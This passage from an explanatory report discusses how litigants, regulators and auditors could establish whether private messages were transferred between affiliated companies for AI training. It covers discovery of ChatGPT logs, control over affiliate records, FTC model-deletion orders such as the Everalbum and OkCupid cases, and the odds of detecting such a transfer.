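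An expert allowed to search only for exact phrases will miss messages in which B has removed names or corrected the spelling. It would be better to agree in advance on a few hundred distinctive messages, with several variants of each, and to search for them in B's raw files as well as the cleaned training mix.

A second dispute concerned ChatGPT's logs. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. That requirement ended in September. The court later ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that most of them were irrelevant to the case and that handing them over would harm users' privacy, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

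These logs record what the model wrote, not what OpenAI trained it on. If B's logs contained an unusual private message word for word, an auditor would still have to check that the user hadn't pasted it into the conversation and that the chatbot hadn't looked it up.

### Getting records from an affiliate

Someone who sues B will also want A's export log. Under Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". B doesn't possess A's log, so the dispute would be about control, which US courts define in two main ways.

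- In some courts, including the federal courts in California, B controls a document only if it has a legal right to get it. A contract that lets B inspect A's records would count. Having the same owner may not be enough.
- Federal courts in New York also ask whether B has the practical ability to get it. If B's staff regularly obtain files from A by asking, a judge could order B to ask for this one.

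A parent company normally controls the records of a subsidiary it owns outright, because it can order the subsidiary to hand them over. Control is harder to show between sister companies, since neither can give the other orders. Courts look at whether one acted for the other in the matter, whether they share officers, and whether they exchange documents in the ordinary course of business. The simplest approach may be to demand the records from the common owner. The FTC addressed its demand about OkCupid to the parent company, Match Group.

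A US court can order a company under its jurisdiction to produce documents the company controls, even if a foreign affiliate holds them abroad. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, the US Supreme Court decided that parties don't have to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for obtaining evidence through foreign authorities, and that a foreign law against disclosure does not remove a US court's power to order it. But judges have to weigh the importance of the documents, how specific the request is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and the interests of the other country.

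Courts don't always accept that a company controls documents held by an affiliate. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to make the US firm Coopers & Lybrand produce documents held by the Swiss member of its international network. The firms shared a name, but the US firm had no legal right to the Swiss firm's files.

So if A were an Irish company, the result might depend on where someone sued B and what the two companies had agreed. European data protection law could also restrict sending the messages to the United States. A request would have a better chance if it left out the message text and covered only the date of the export, the number of messages, the file's hash and the recipient's name. The person suing could also use the Hague Convention to ask the Irish authorities for evidence from A, though this is usually slower.

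### Checking that a company has deleted a model

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the photos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

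The OkCupid settlement contains no such duty. Clarifai had the models, but the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing and it was not a party to the order. It still certified its deletion to the FTC eight days after the settlement was filed. Clarifai also told Trahan's office that it had not shared the data with third parties, but it did not disclose how long it had used the models. The Next Web notes that it is unknown whether anything derived from them still exists elsewhere.

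A certificate like Clarifai's is a company's statement about itself. It deserves more trust than a press release because making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, but no public account describes an independent inspection of Clarifai's systems. Under the settlement, the FTC can demand documents from OkCupid and Match and interview their staff, but it would need a separate demand to check Clarifai.

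An inspector could confirm that a company had removed a model from its storage and backups, and that its product now ran on a different model. It is much harder to confirm that no copy exists on an engineer's laptop or a customer's server. A later model might also have been built from the deleted weights or trained on the deleted model's answers.

Deleting a model can destroy the evidence needed to check whether other models were derived from it. The most reliable test compares the models' weights, so someone has to keep the old weights. Before B deleted a model trained on A's messages, an independent firm could store an encrypted copy for a fixed period and use it only for comparisons. The copy would contain traces of private messages, so a regulator might prefer the firm to keep only the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Comparing answers is a weaker test, and neither approach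 would reliably detect distillation.

### How much to expect from an investigation

Compulsory powers are the best way to learn the route and terms of a transfer, but regulators need a reason to use them. In the OkCupid case, the reason was a newspaper article published five years after the transfer. Regulators can sometimes act without a leak. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 1,222 supervisory contacts with organisations in 2025, including 498 with multinational technology companies, and started 57 percent of them itself, according to Arthur Cox. In talks about AI agents, it secured promises from companies within weeks not to train on private messages, according to its statement of December 2026. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents from developers.

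Most transfers between companies probably never attract an investigation, so the absence of one is very weak evidence that no transfer happened. Suppose an auditor puts the chance that A gave B the messages at 50 percent, and that one such transfer in ten would become public within five years. If nothing becomes public in that time, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent. If an investigator with full access to both companies' records would find nine transfers in ten, a search that found nothing should lower the estimate from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Both detection rates are guesses, but the difference between them is likely to be large.

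The second figure applies only if the records still exist. Companies routinely delete old emails and logs, and in the United States they generally have to stop only once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation. A user or employee who suspects a transfer has good reason to complain early and name the file, the approximate date and the people involved, because a specific complaint makes it harder for either company to justify deleting those records.
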